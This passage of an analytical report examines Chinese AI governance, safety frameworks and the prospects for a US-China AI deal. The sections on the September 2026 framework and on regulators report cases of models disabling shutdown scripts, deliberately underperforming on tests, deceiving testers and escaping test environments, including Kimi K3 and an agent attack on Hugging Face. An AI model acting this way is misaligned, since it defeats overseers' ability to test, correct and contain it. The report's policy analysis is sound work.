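The public has no formal role in this. People can complain online about scams and lost jobs, and many discussed a court's ruling that a company broke the law by firing an employee because AI had taken over his work. But they can't easily organise, because Xi's government has crushed the independent associations and imprisoned many of the lawyers who might have helped them.

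### Who would negotiate, approve and carry out a deal

China has used different negotiators at different times. Diplomats spoke for it in Geneva in 2024. The first AI dialogue with the Trump administration, in September 2026, was part of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce announced it along with progress on tariffs. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also described it as part of the economic talks. Holding the dialogue within trade talks probably makes it easier to exchange a promise about AI for one about tariffs or chips, but it may also mean that fewer participants know how to test a model.

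Xi and the Standing Committee would almost certainly have to agree to a limit on training before anyone signed it, because it would affect both economic growth and military power. Xi himself raised AI safety with Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Formal approval would follow. China's constitution lets the State Council conclude treaties and the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, ratify important ones. An incident hotline would probably not need ratification, but a binding limit on training might. To apply a deal at home, the State Council could issue regulations without a vote in the legislature, which would be quicker than passing a law. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but by 2025 more pressing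 economic problems had taken priority.

The ministries would then have to carry out the deal, and it would matter which of them was in charge. The industry ministry wants Chinese AI companies to grow, so it might interpret a limit on training more leniently than the Cyberspace Administration would. Local governments would help carry out the deal, which would have to apply even in China's 17 AI pilot zones, where companies may bypass certain rules.

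None of these civilian bodies controls the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Party's Central Military Commission. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A deal that covered military AI would need the commission's consent as well.

### CnAISDA

Until 2025, China had no obvious counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes in countries such as Britain and the United States, which study the dangers of advanced AI and in some cases test models. Several Chinese groups wanted the role. Rival institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some put up websites claiming to represent a national institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brought many of the main institutions together when it launched in February 2025, during an international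 AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as apparently the government's answer to who would represent China.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Its eight founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two research centres linked to the industry ministry. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

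Three people associated with Tsinghua give CnAISDA much of its standing:

- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been its main public champion, although its website did not list her in mid-2025. She runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks.
- Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xi has sent him a public letter of praise.
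- Xue Lan advises the State Council. He also chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021.

Fu has said that the Chinese government supported the creation of CnAISDA. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, later confirmed this publicly. CnAISDA now describes itself as "Representing China" in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*. That event, held in Shanghai in July 2026, drew more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies.

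It is therefore well established that the government backs CnAISDA, but the organization's powers are unclear. Singer and colleagues could not determine which ministry, if any, it answered to. In 2025 it had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own, whereas the British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of its members test models, but CnAISDA itself did not appear able to require companies to submit to testing. It also played no visible part in the official delegation to Paris. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* reports that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led that delegation as Xi's special envoy, and lists the launch of CnAISDA as a separate event.

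Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's members may be influencing Xi, because the official summary of a Politburo session in April 2025 called for "risk warning, and emergency response" systems for AI. The Party could also have taken those ideas from elsewhere. Singer and colleagues also believe the government backs CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Foreigners who persuade its members have reached some well-placed advisers, but there is no sign that those advisers can promise anything for the state.

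American policy makes even these contacts harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its entity list, which bars listed organisations from receiving controlled American goods without a licence. Talking with the academy remains legal, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage it.

### Leeway or control

Foreigners listening to Yao or Xue need a way to tell whether they are hearing a personal opinion. Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, offers one in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. He accepts that prudent scholars avoid contradicting the Party, and that some repeat messages whether or not they agree. But he argues that scholars have considerable leeway in their own fields when the leadership hasn't reached a clear position, so what they choose to say is some guide to what they think.

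Elmgren also doubts that the warnings are a show for foreigners. Most of his sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. In 2015, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about machines surpassing the human brain. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI, three years before the plenum took up AI safety. Still, Elmgren doesn't take every warning at face value. He suspects that some experts, particularly those whose interest is recent and shallow, want to join a global class of farsighted visionaries. He also notes that Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, is chief scientist at a company that sells AI security. Elmgren picked his three scientists partly because they are unusually vocal about safety, so their views don't show how common such worries are.

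Wang begins with censorship in China. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, and others that warned AI would lower the quality of creative work. In 2019, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway. When she later warned that a national online identity system would extend the state's control over people's lives, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Wang concludes that American negotiators should not mistake Beijing's stated priorities for the full range of Chinese concerns.

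If Elmgren is right, Chinese experts should disagree with one another, in Chinese, about questions the leadership has left open, and disagree less once the leadership takes a position. If Wang is right, criticism should disappear, however strongly people feel, wherever it concerns the state's own use of AI or could unite them against a policy.

Their examples are consistent with both predictions. Elmgren's scientists mostly talk about machines escaping human control, which need not embarrass anyone in government. Lao talked about government surveillance. She and Zhang Bo both work at Tsinghua, so the difference in how freely they could speak probably has more to do with the subject than the institution.

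If both are right, the warning in Huang's 2021 paper is better evidence of his own views than a similar warning would be today. Xi called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", so a professor who now says the same thing may be sincere or may simply be following him.

A scientist who called for something the leadership had not endorsed, such as a halt to Chinese training runs, would reveal more. Huang came close in 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. But no Chinese company had a model at that level, so the pause would have had little effect on China at the time. He later said the right response to the risks was to build stronger defences rather than slow AI down.

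### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement whose speaker would lose nothing if it were false. It may be true, but a listener needs other evidence to know that. A costly signal is an act that a party would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said.

A Chinese scientist who warned in English, at a conference abroad, that AI could escape human control would lose very little by saying so without believing it, and might gain invitations and prestige. The Chinese government also benefits from appearing responsible. CnAISDA seems to adapt its name to its audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Such warnings are therefore weak evidence of real concern, especially on the government's part. They are somewhat better evidence of a scientist's own views when made in China, as when Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that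 if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

The same warning in a Chinese policy journal would impress few foreigners and might annoy officials whose job is to promote AI, so it is better evidence of what its author believes, unless the leadership has already said the same. After the 2024 plenum, a senior official from Jiangsu province used an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, to call for research on "frontier safety technology". The official was elaborating on policy the Party had already set, which carries little risk. Neither kind of article commits the state to anything.

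Spending on safety research can make such statements more credible. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory supports one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. Huang's academy has produced much less safety research, despite his warnings.

A binding rule that costs Chinese companies money is a costly signal from the state, because the government gives up some growth to enforce it. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI is an example. It requires companies to evaluate their systems for *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and it provides a basis for penalties. But Singer and colleagues found that these evaluations focus mainly on politically sensitive content. The regulation is strong evidence that Beijing will make companies pay to protect its control of information, but much weaker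 evidence that it would do so to prevent a loss of control over AI. Regulators also softened the draft to give development equal weight, so they limited the costs they would impose even for a political priority.

A comparable signal about frontier AI would be a rule requiring companies to test for dangerous capabilities and withhold models that fail. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found that taking part in international safety discussions had not yet led China to require rigorous testing at home. Voluntary pledges are weaker evidence. DeepSeek joined the December 2024 pledges but not the second round in July 2025. Later that year AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. In September 2026 Chinese authorities released a third version of their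 AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their list of risks and recommends safeguards.

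## What Chinese leaders and experts want from AI and fear from it

The refusal argument starts from two separate claims, that China's leaders aim to build AGI first and that they do not fear it enough to stop. A government could have no interest in winning a race to AGI and still see no reason to hold its companies back. It could also race while very afraid of AGI, as some people at American AI companies seem to be doing.

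### A policy built around using AI

AI Plus (人工智能+), which the State Council set out in August 2025, is the Chinese government's current programme for AI. It aims to spread AI throughout society so that new technology leads to new uses, which in turn lead to better technology, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), an AI safety report from CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute.

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thinks they want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. He says they and most of the Chinese AI industry care more about cheap models, wide adoption and robots than about having the most capable model. AI for robots is a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a key target for a new $138 billion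 state venture capital fund.

There are ordinary economic reasons for this. Beijing wants to move the economy away from low-cost exports and hopes AI will help, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke explained in The Wire China in 2025. They also reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and thought present methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Local officials have their own incentives. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Asia Society published four signed accounts, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which note that regional leaders are accountable for jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A new AI system for a port or a hospital probably helps with more of these than a very expensive training run would.

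In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who studies AI and hacking at Georgetown University, reached a similar view from a security perspective. He told a congressional commission that American companies are racing to build AGI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself, while China is racing "to maximize reach". Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for many purposes, which takes customers from American companies and reduces the leverage Washington would have if those companies supplied the world. He warned the commission against mirror imaging, or assuming that China shares America's fixation on the leading edge.

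Chinese accounts of the same question are rarer in English. One is *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* by Lu (2026), of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a state-linked think tank. Lu points out that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. He describes the United States as following a "model-centric path", in which a few large companies concentrate money and computing power on better models. He says China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state coordinates the building of computing networks, data systems and places to apply AI.

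Lu describes both China and the US as being on a path towards AGI, though Western authors could easily misquote him as saying that China doesn't want it. In his account, China treats AGI as a capability to build into the whole economy rather than betting everything on one breakthrough. He considers both paths rational, which is a safe conclusion for a scholar at a state-linked institute. A term's absence from published strategies is also only weak evidence about unpublished ones.

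### Evidence on the other side

Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alvin Wang Graylin, who visited the Shanghai conference in July 2026 for the Asia Society, reports that DeepSeek is moving towards models that handle more than text because it believes AGI requires this. He also describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with a valuation that depends on expected state support. If he is right, the company's goal is harder to separate from the government's.

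Graylin adds that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. He thinks this difference may cause misunderstanding with Americans. American companies also want AI that can do human work, but the Chinese definition seems to leave out the other half of Lohn's description, a system that improves itself until its owner has a runaway advantage. Someone who expects a very good worker may be content to have one a year later if it is cheaper, while someone who expects a runaway advantage will want to be first almost no matter what it takes.

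State spending on chips is harder to interpret, because the same chips could train a frontier model or run a hospital's software. Chan says China has a programme like the Manhattan Project, but for making chips. Chinese firms supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Paul Triolo, another of the Asia Society's contributors, expects the government to work with Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to allocate the most advanced production capacity.

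Chinese spending on AI itself looks small for a race. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion over three years. By Chan's figures, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government convinced that AGI would settle the rivalry with the United States would presumably try to close more of that gap, although more money wouldn't get China the chips that SMIC can't make and the US government won't let it buy.

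Chan also told the committee that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. The United States pursues military uses of AI too, and most of them don't require AGI, though hacking may be the exception. Lohn thinks China had limited reason to steal American AI until recently, but that this is changing because the best models now give an advantage in finding software flaws. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from general release, so China could learn what the model could do only by stealing it.

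On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model for cybersecurity could seriously endanger the country's critical information infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Being several months behind matters much more if the leader's model can break into power stations than if it only writes better essays. This gives Beijing a defensive reason to care about the frontier, even if it does not want to win a race to AGI.

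### The fast-follower reading

Some observers combine this evidence into a strategy they call "fast follow". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes it most fully. In its account, China accepts weaker models while it works to match American chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. The essay estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power, which gives it a lead of one or two years, and that China uses smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep that lead from growing to four or five. China then tries to win by putting its weaker models to use sooner in robots, drones and weapons, while the United States uses its better models to answer questions in data centres.

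The essay draws mostly on personal conversations, so it is better evidence of what American observers believe than of what Chinese planners intend. Chan's testimony supports many parts of the essay's account, including the lag, the chip programme and the emphasis on adoption, but it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing chose the lag.

The essay infers from this strategy that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence or in AI that rapidly improves itself, with Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as a notable exception. If they did, they would not be so calm about being a year or two behind. This inference is weak, because a government that can't get enough chips has to accept the gap whatever it believes. Chan says that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency "largely out of necessity". A country desperate to win but short of chips would get more out of each chip, copy the leader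 and build factories, much as a country content to follow would.

Beijing's priorities are clearer in cases where it had a choice. Washington loosened its controls on some AI chips in late 2025. Lohn testified that by April 2026 China had bought none of them, even though Chinese companies were short of chips. The government apparently preferred to protect its own chipmakers. That is hard to explain if its first priority was to reach AGI before the Americans, but it fits well with the view that China is a fast follower. However, the refusal may have held back Chinese AI less than it seems. Graylin found that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced American-designed chips, which they access through partners abroad.

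Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and Xi renewed China's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026. Loke, writing for the Asia Society, takes this as an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. The commitment may not last. Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. But heads of laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop releasing their models openly.

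The strongest evidence against the fast-follower reading would be Beijing taking scarce chips from many companies and giving them to one project, as *AI 2027* imagined, because that would sacrifice the spread of AI through the economy for a better model. Large purchases of American chips in place of Huawei's, or a national target that includes AGI, would also count against it. Restrictions on publishing models would be more ambiguous, because Beijing might impose them to win a race, to stop foreigners from copying Chinese techniques or to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

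The reading could also go out of date. A country can be comfortable following only as long as its leaders think second place is safe, and Chen's article suggests that at least one senior official doubts that it is.

### Official warnings before September 2026

Chinese regulators wrote about AI escaping human control well before Xi spoke of it in public. In September 2024 they published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Straits Times, the framework said it could not be ruled out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

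Senior leaders used milder language. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He was arguing for safety as a way to go faster. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan in Shanghai that called for releasing the potential of AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. "Controllable" (可控) is an old term in Chinese AI policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, warns in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Li's use of the term is therefore little evidence that he was worried about humans losing control of AI.

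Less prominent documents went further. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. That seems reasonable, although the listing doesn't show which catastrophe the planners had in mind. In September 2025 the second version of the framework described a sudden "leap" in machine intelligence and added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website later explained that the principle concerned threats to human survival.

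Guidelines issued in May 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were more practical. Three government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and said that users should still make the final decision.

According to Arcesati, Xi's speech in July was the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. In the July speech he also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said that AI should always remain under human control. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it in a list, whereas Xi gave it prominence, as he had at a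 science conference a few days before.

### The framework of September 14, 2026

The most detailed official account of what could go wrong with AI is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Research institutes and companies helped draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

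The preface refers to recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), meaning AI that speeds up its own development. The phrase would have been surprising in a Chinese government text a few years ago. *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had cited the same process that month as a reason for caution. The preface says AI has already begun to show (已显现出) this tendency, but it treats loss of control as an open question. It calls for "attention and vigilance", in Bloomberg's translation, over whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and manage.

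This is some evidence against the claim that the Chinese don't believe in recursive self-improvement, since at least some people who write official standards think it has started. It is less clear whether the leadership agrees, and whether anyone expects self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

Other passages read like the work of a Western safety laboratory. TC260 warns that developers may not align a model well enough in training (安全对齐不充分) for it to absorb its safety rules. It describes models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their capabilities and refuse instructions. A boxed section lists reported cases in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The last case sounds like the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing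 site Hugging Face in July. TC260 also wants research towards agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks (灾难性风险).

In the same document, TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean opinion column in OhmyNews, notes that the document also covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides.

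The framework is also not binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said it might still have an effect because regulators can use it as a standard when they judge a company, and customers may trust companies that follow it. His state television interview appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

The framework also helps with a phrase that Xi used in July and that the Foreign Ministry repeated in September. Xi spoke of 内生和衍生风险, which translators have rendered in several ways. TC260 divides risks into three classes, and two of them carry the names Xi used:

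| Chinese term | English renderings | Examples in the 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| 内生 | Inherent, intrinsic, internal | Invented answers, poisoned training data, models that deceive testers, supplies cut off by export controls |
| 应用 | Application | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, cyberattacks that AI carries out |
| 衍生 | Secondary, derivative, external | Harm to social structures, the environment, culture and ethics; AI escaping human control |

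Arcesati thinks Xi's mention of inherent risks may signal that he worries about flaws in the design of models. Loke translates the pair of terms as "internal" and "external" and reads them as the two main Western concerns, AI that its makers can't control and AI that people misuse. The table gives some reason to doubt both readings. "Inherent" covers everything from made-up facts to American chip policy, so the word alone isn't evidence that Xi fears misaligned AI. Misuse belongs to the class that Xi left out, and escape from human control comes under "secondary". Xi may not have meant the terms in the table's strict sense, but his reference to loss of control is much better evidence of what worries him than this phrase.

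### Whether Beijing means what Western researchers mean

Specialists who followed the Shanghai conference disagree about how much the official language reveals. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it, meaning whether an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before Xi spoke, suggested to her a broader idea of human control, which involved preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose these even if its AI systems obeyed every order.

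Xiaomeng Lu is more hopeful, though she also sees self-interest. She argues that while Chinese models were well behind, officials could regard the dangers of the most advanced models as distant and concentrate on how businesses used AI. Those dangers are more immediate now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. But China also wants foreign customers and a leading role in global governance, and appearing to share other countries' worries makes both easier to get. Lu leaves open whether China will act on those worries.

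The Asia Society's collection contains conflicting views. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The authorities want to know whether a chatbot will say something politically sensitive. He found that chemical and biological misuse got little attention and that loss of control got almost none in the laboratories, though some safety institutes were taking an interest in it. Companies treated safety as a matter of compliance. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress in Beijing.

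After the same conference, Triolo thought Chinese ideas about safety had changed a great deal in a year. The Chinese word for safety used to mean mainly public order and social stability, and he saw this beginning to change. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on testing advanced models throughout their development impressed him. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

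Both may be right about the people they met. Graylin's account relies on companies and people near the regulators, and Triolo's on the institutes that study safety. Triolo notes that there is little public evidence the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, so the people who worry most about frontier AI don't appear to have power over the people who build it. Graylin's report deserves some extra weight because he rejects the idea of an AI race and favours cooperation with China, a case that would have been easier to make if he had found regulators worried about runaway AI.

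But his description of the regulators now looks too sweeping. The Cyberspace Administration oversaw the September framework, including its passages on deceptive models. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the agency, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters report, quotes her.

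Graylin's claim about what regulators enforce is better supported. Zhang and colleagues found that the rules China has added since its 2023 regulation on generative AI still mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. A 2025 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and personal rights. The researchers, most of them at Chinese universities, want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks, which suggests that the current rules don't require them.

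China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. If it requires companies to test whether a model deceives its testers or evades shutdown, Graylin's view of the regulators will need revising. If it covers only privacy, permissions and illegal content, he will have been mostly right. Chen's warning was about American models, which a Chinese official can easily call dangerous. Beijing's response to accidents with Chinese models would be better evidence of how worried it is. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. A penalty or a delayed release after an incident like that would suggest that Beijing is concerned about its own models too.

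### Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi

The clearest Chinese warnings about AI still come from scientists. Andrew Yao, who told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that people might be "eliminated", signed an international statement that September with Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang. The statement called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", according to Zhang and colleagues. The Politburo session that called for emergency response systems came seven months later, but emergency planning is routine in Chinese government, so the timing is weak evidence that Yao influenced Xi.

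Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies catastrophic risks, including threats to humanity's survival, and AI agents that act independently. It has also produced a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), written by an international group the two led, proposes a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, universities and state institutes. The group discussed humanity's long-term safety and also complained that export controls were leaving less room for cooperation. Zeng, one of China's most outspoken scientists on human extinction, thus put his name to a report that treats American policy as part of the problem, perhaps out of conviction or perhaps to hold a broad coalition together.

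Yao and Zeng show that well-informed people in China fear much the same things as their Western colleagues. Brian Tse, who runs the safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. He is in a good position to know, though he works mostly with experts who already care about the subject. The advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described in 2025 didn't expect AGI soon, and people who think a danger is decades away will not give up much to avoid it. These accounts are also less independent than they appear. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with Zeng, and Loke wrote for both The Wire China and the Asia Society, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected sources would be.

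### How much of the claim survives

Little evidence supports the claim that China's leaders aim to build AGI first. Published policy points towards wide use of AI and independence from American suppliers, and Beijing seems to have put its own chip industry ahead of faster progress when it had to choose. A secret programme is possible, but one large enough to overtake the United States would use so many of China's scarce chips that other companies would probably notice. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that some leading Chinese companies want AGI, that the state supports at least one of them, and that Beijing wants to stay close enough to the frontier that American models can't endanger it. Nobody can be sure how long even this will hold, because most of the evidence about China's aims dates from before its security minister publicly worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos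 and its successors.

The statement that China's leaders don't fear AGI enough to stop is better supported. Their fears have become more specific since 2024, and Xi has expressed them in his own speeches. But Reuters seems right that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern through standards, regulation and oversight. Ding's brakes are meant to let AI development go faster, and the September framework puts innovation first, though it also raises concerns about machines that improve themselves.

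Chinese officials have been explaining how they will manage AI at home while the United States continues developing it, and Washington is doing much the same. Their statements don't show that China would refuse to stop if the United States stopped too. They are consistent with a government that would exchange information about tests and accidents fairly readily, because that helps it manage the danger, but would need a strong reason to accept a halt.

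## Willingness to bargain, and what each side could trade

The refusal argument is that nothing on offer would persuade China's leaders to accept a deal. That could be true of some deals but not others, so nobody can say whether China is "willing to bargain" over AI without specifying the deal and what China would get in return.

A party's reservation point is the worst terms it would accept rather than go without a deal. A homeowner who would sell for $300,000 but no less has a reservation point of $300,000, however friendly they are to potential buyers.

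### Goodwill, talks and opening demands

In November 2026 Xi Jinping broke with protocol to meet Donald Trump at Shenzhen airport, where the two men hugged. Trump called the welcome "a big win". But *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the official Chinese account of their talks mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths, minerals that American industry needs and China largely controls. Such goodwill requires no concessions and doesn't show what Xi would accept.

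Readiness to talk is also weak evidence of willingness to bargain. A government may want talks because they could lead to a deal, or because they put off something worse. In May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute at a Taiwanese university, thinks Xi's goal at his three summits with Trump in 2026 was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

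An opening demand can also make a party look harder to satisfy than it is. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. This was her own advice about the AI dialogue, and it may well be good, but an American reader could easily have taken it for a Chinese condition. Xi met Trump on November 19, the same day that a US rule further limiting China's access to AI chips took effect, so new restrictions evidently weren't enough to make him cancel a summit.

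### Why governments hide their reservation points

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rational governments fight wars. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises his two main reasons why governments may still fail to reach one. The first is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can gain by misrepresenting them. The second is the commitment problem, in which a government rejects a good settlement because it expects the other side to break it later. The essay applies both to superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

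Private information makes reservation points hard to find. Suppose Beijing would accept some limit on AI if Washington took ten companies off its entity list. Beijing would do better to ask for fifty and pretend that an offer of thirty was too low. American negotiators know this, so they would discount the demand, perhaps by too much. Powell (2006) describes the trade-off for the side making an offer. A larger offer is more likely to be accepted, but it concedes more than necessary if the other side would have settled for less.

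Fearon's argument doesn't transfer completely to AI, because it is unclear whether a bargain acceptable to both sides exists. Fearon could assume that one exists because war harms everyone who fights. Developing AI without limits doesn't obviously harm everyone who does it, and a government that expects large benefits and little danger may prefer it to any deal another government could offer.

### A worked example

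All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose China's leaders value an AI disaster at −100 and believe that, without a deal, it has a probability of p. If there is no disaster, they expect a benefit of 40 from AI. A deal would slow AI down, which reduces the benefit to 35, but would also halve the chance of disaster. The two outcomes are then worth:

- Without a deal: 40(1 − p) − 100p = 40 − 140p
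- With a deal: 35(1 − p/2) − 100(p/2) = 35 − 67.5p

The deal is better for China when 72.5p is greater than 5, or p is above about 6.9 percent. Below that, China would need another concession to make up the difference.

| Chance of disaster without a deal | Value without a deal | Value with a deal | Side payment China needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37.2 | 33.65 | At least 3.55 |
| 6.9% | About 30.3 | About 30.3 | About 0 |
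| 10% | 26 | 28.25 | None, and it could concede up to 2.25 |

An American safety researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent, and assumes that Beijing does too, would expect China to sign at once. If China's leaders put it at 2 percent, they would want 3.55 more before signing, and the researcher might mistake their refusal for a wish to race at any cost. An analyst who assumed that Beijing's estimate was lower than it is might offer chips for a promise that China would have made without them, or might never ask for the promise.

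Misjudging the benefit matters as much. Suppose the leaders put the risk at 2 percent but care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model, so they would lose only 1 instead of 5 by slowing down. They would sign without a payment. If they expected a benefit of 50 from going ahead without a deal, they would want a payment of 6.75 even at a 10 percent risk. The dispute over whether China is racing to AGI is therefore very important for a deal.

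The example also assumes that the deal works. If the leaders expected the United States to cheat, and so thought the deal would cut the risk by only a quarter, they would sign without payment only if they put the risk above about 12.9 percent. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

Washington also has a reservation point. If the only concession worth 3.55 to Beijing would hurt the United States more than the deal helped it, the two governments would not reach a deal, even if both acted in good faith.

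### What each side holds

The best concessions require little sacrifice from one side and are valuable to the other. The table lists the main advantages each government could trade, with evidence that Beijing values each one highly and evidence that it might not.

| Advantage | Evidence of high value to Beijing | Evidence of lower value |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds** | | |
| Advanced chips | Chinese buyers pay about three times last year's price | Beijing blocks most imports of chips that Washington has approved |
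| Chipmaking equipment and parts | Officials asked for memory chips in 2025; contacts in Shanghai asked for access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2026 | The same contacts expected China to have its own most advanced machines in about five years |
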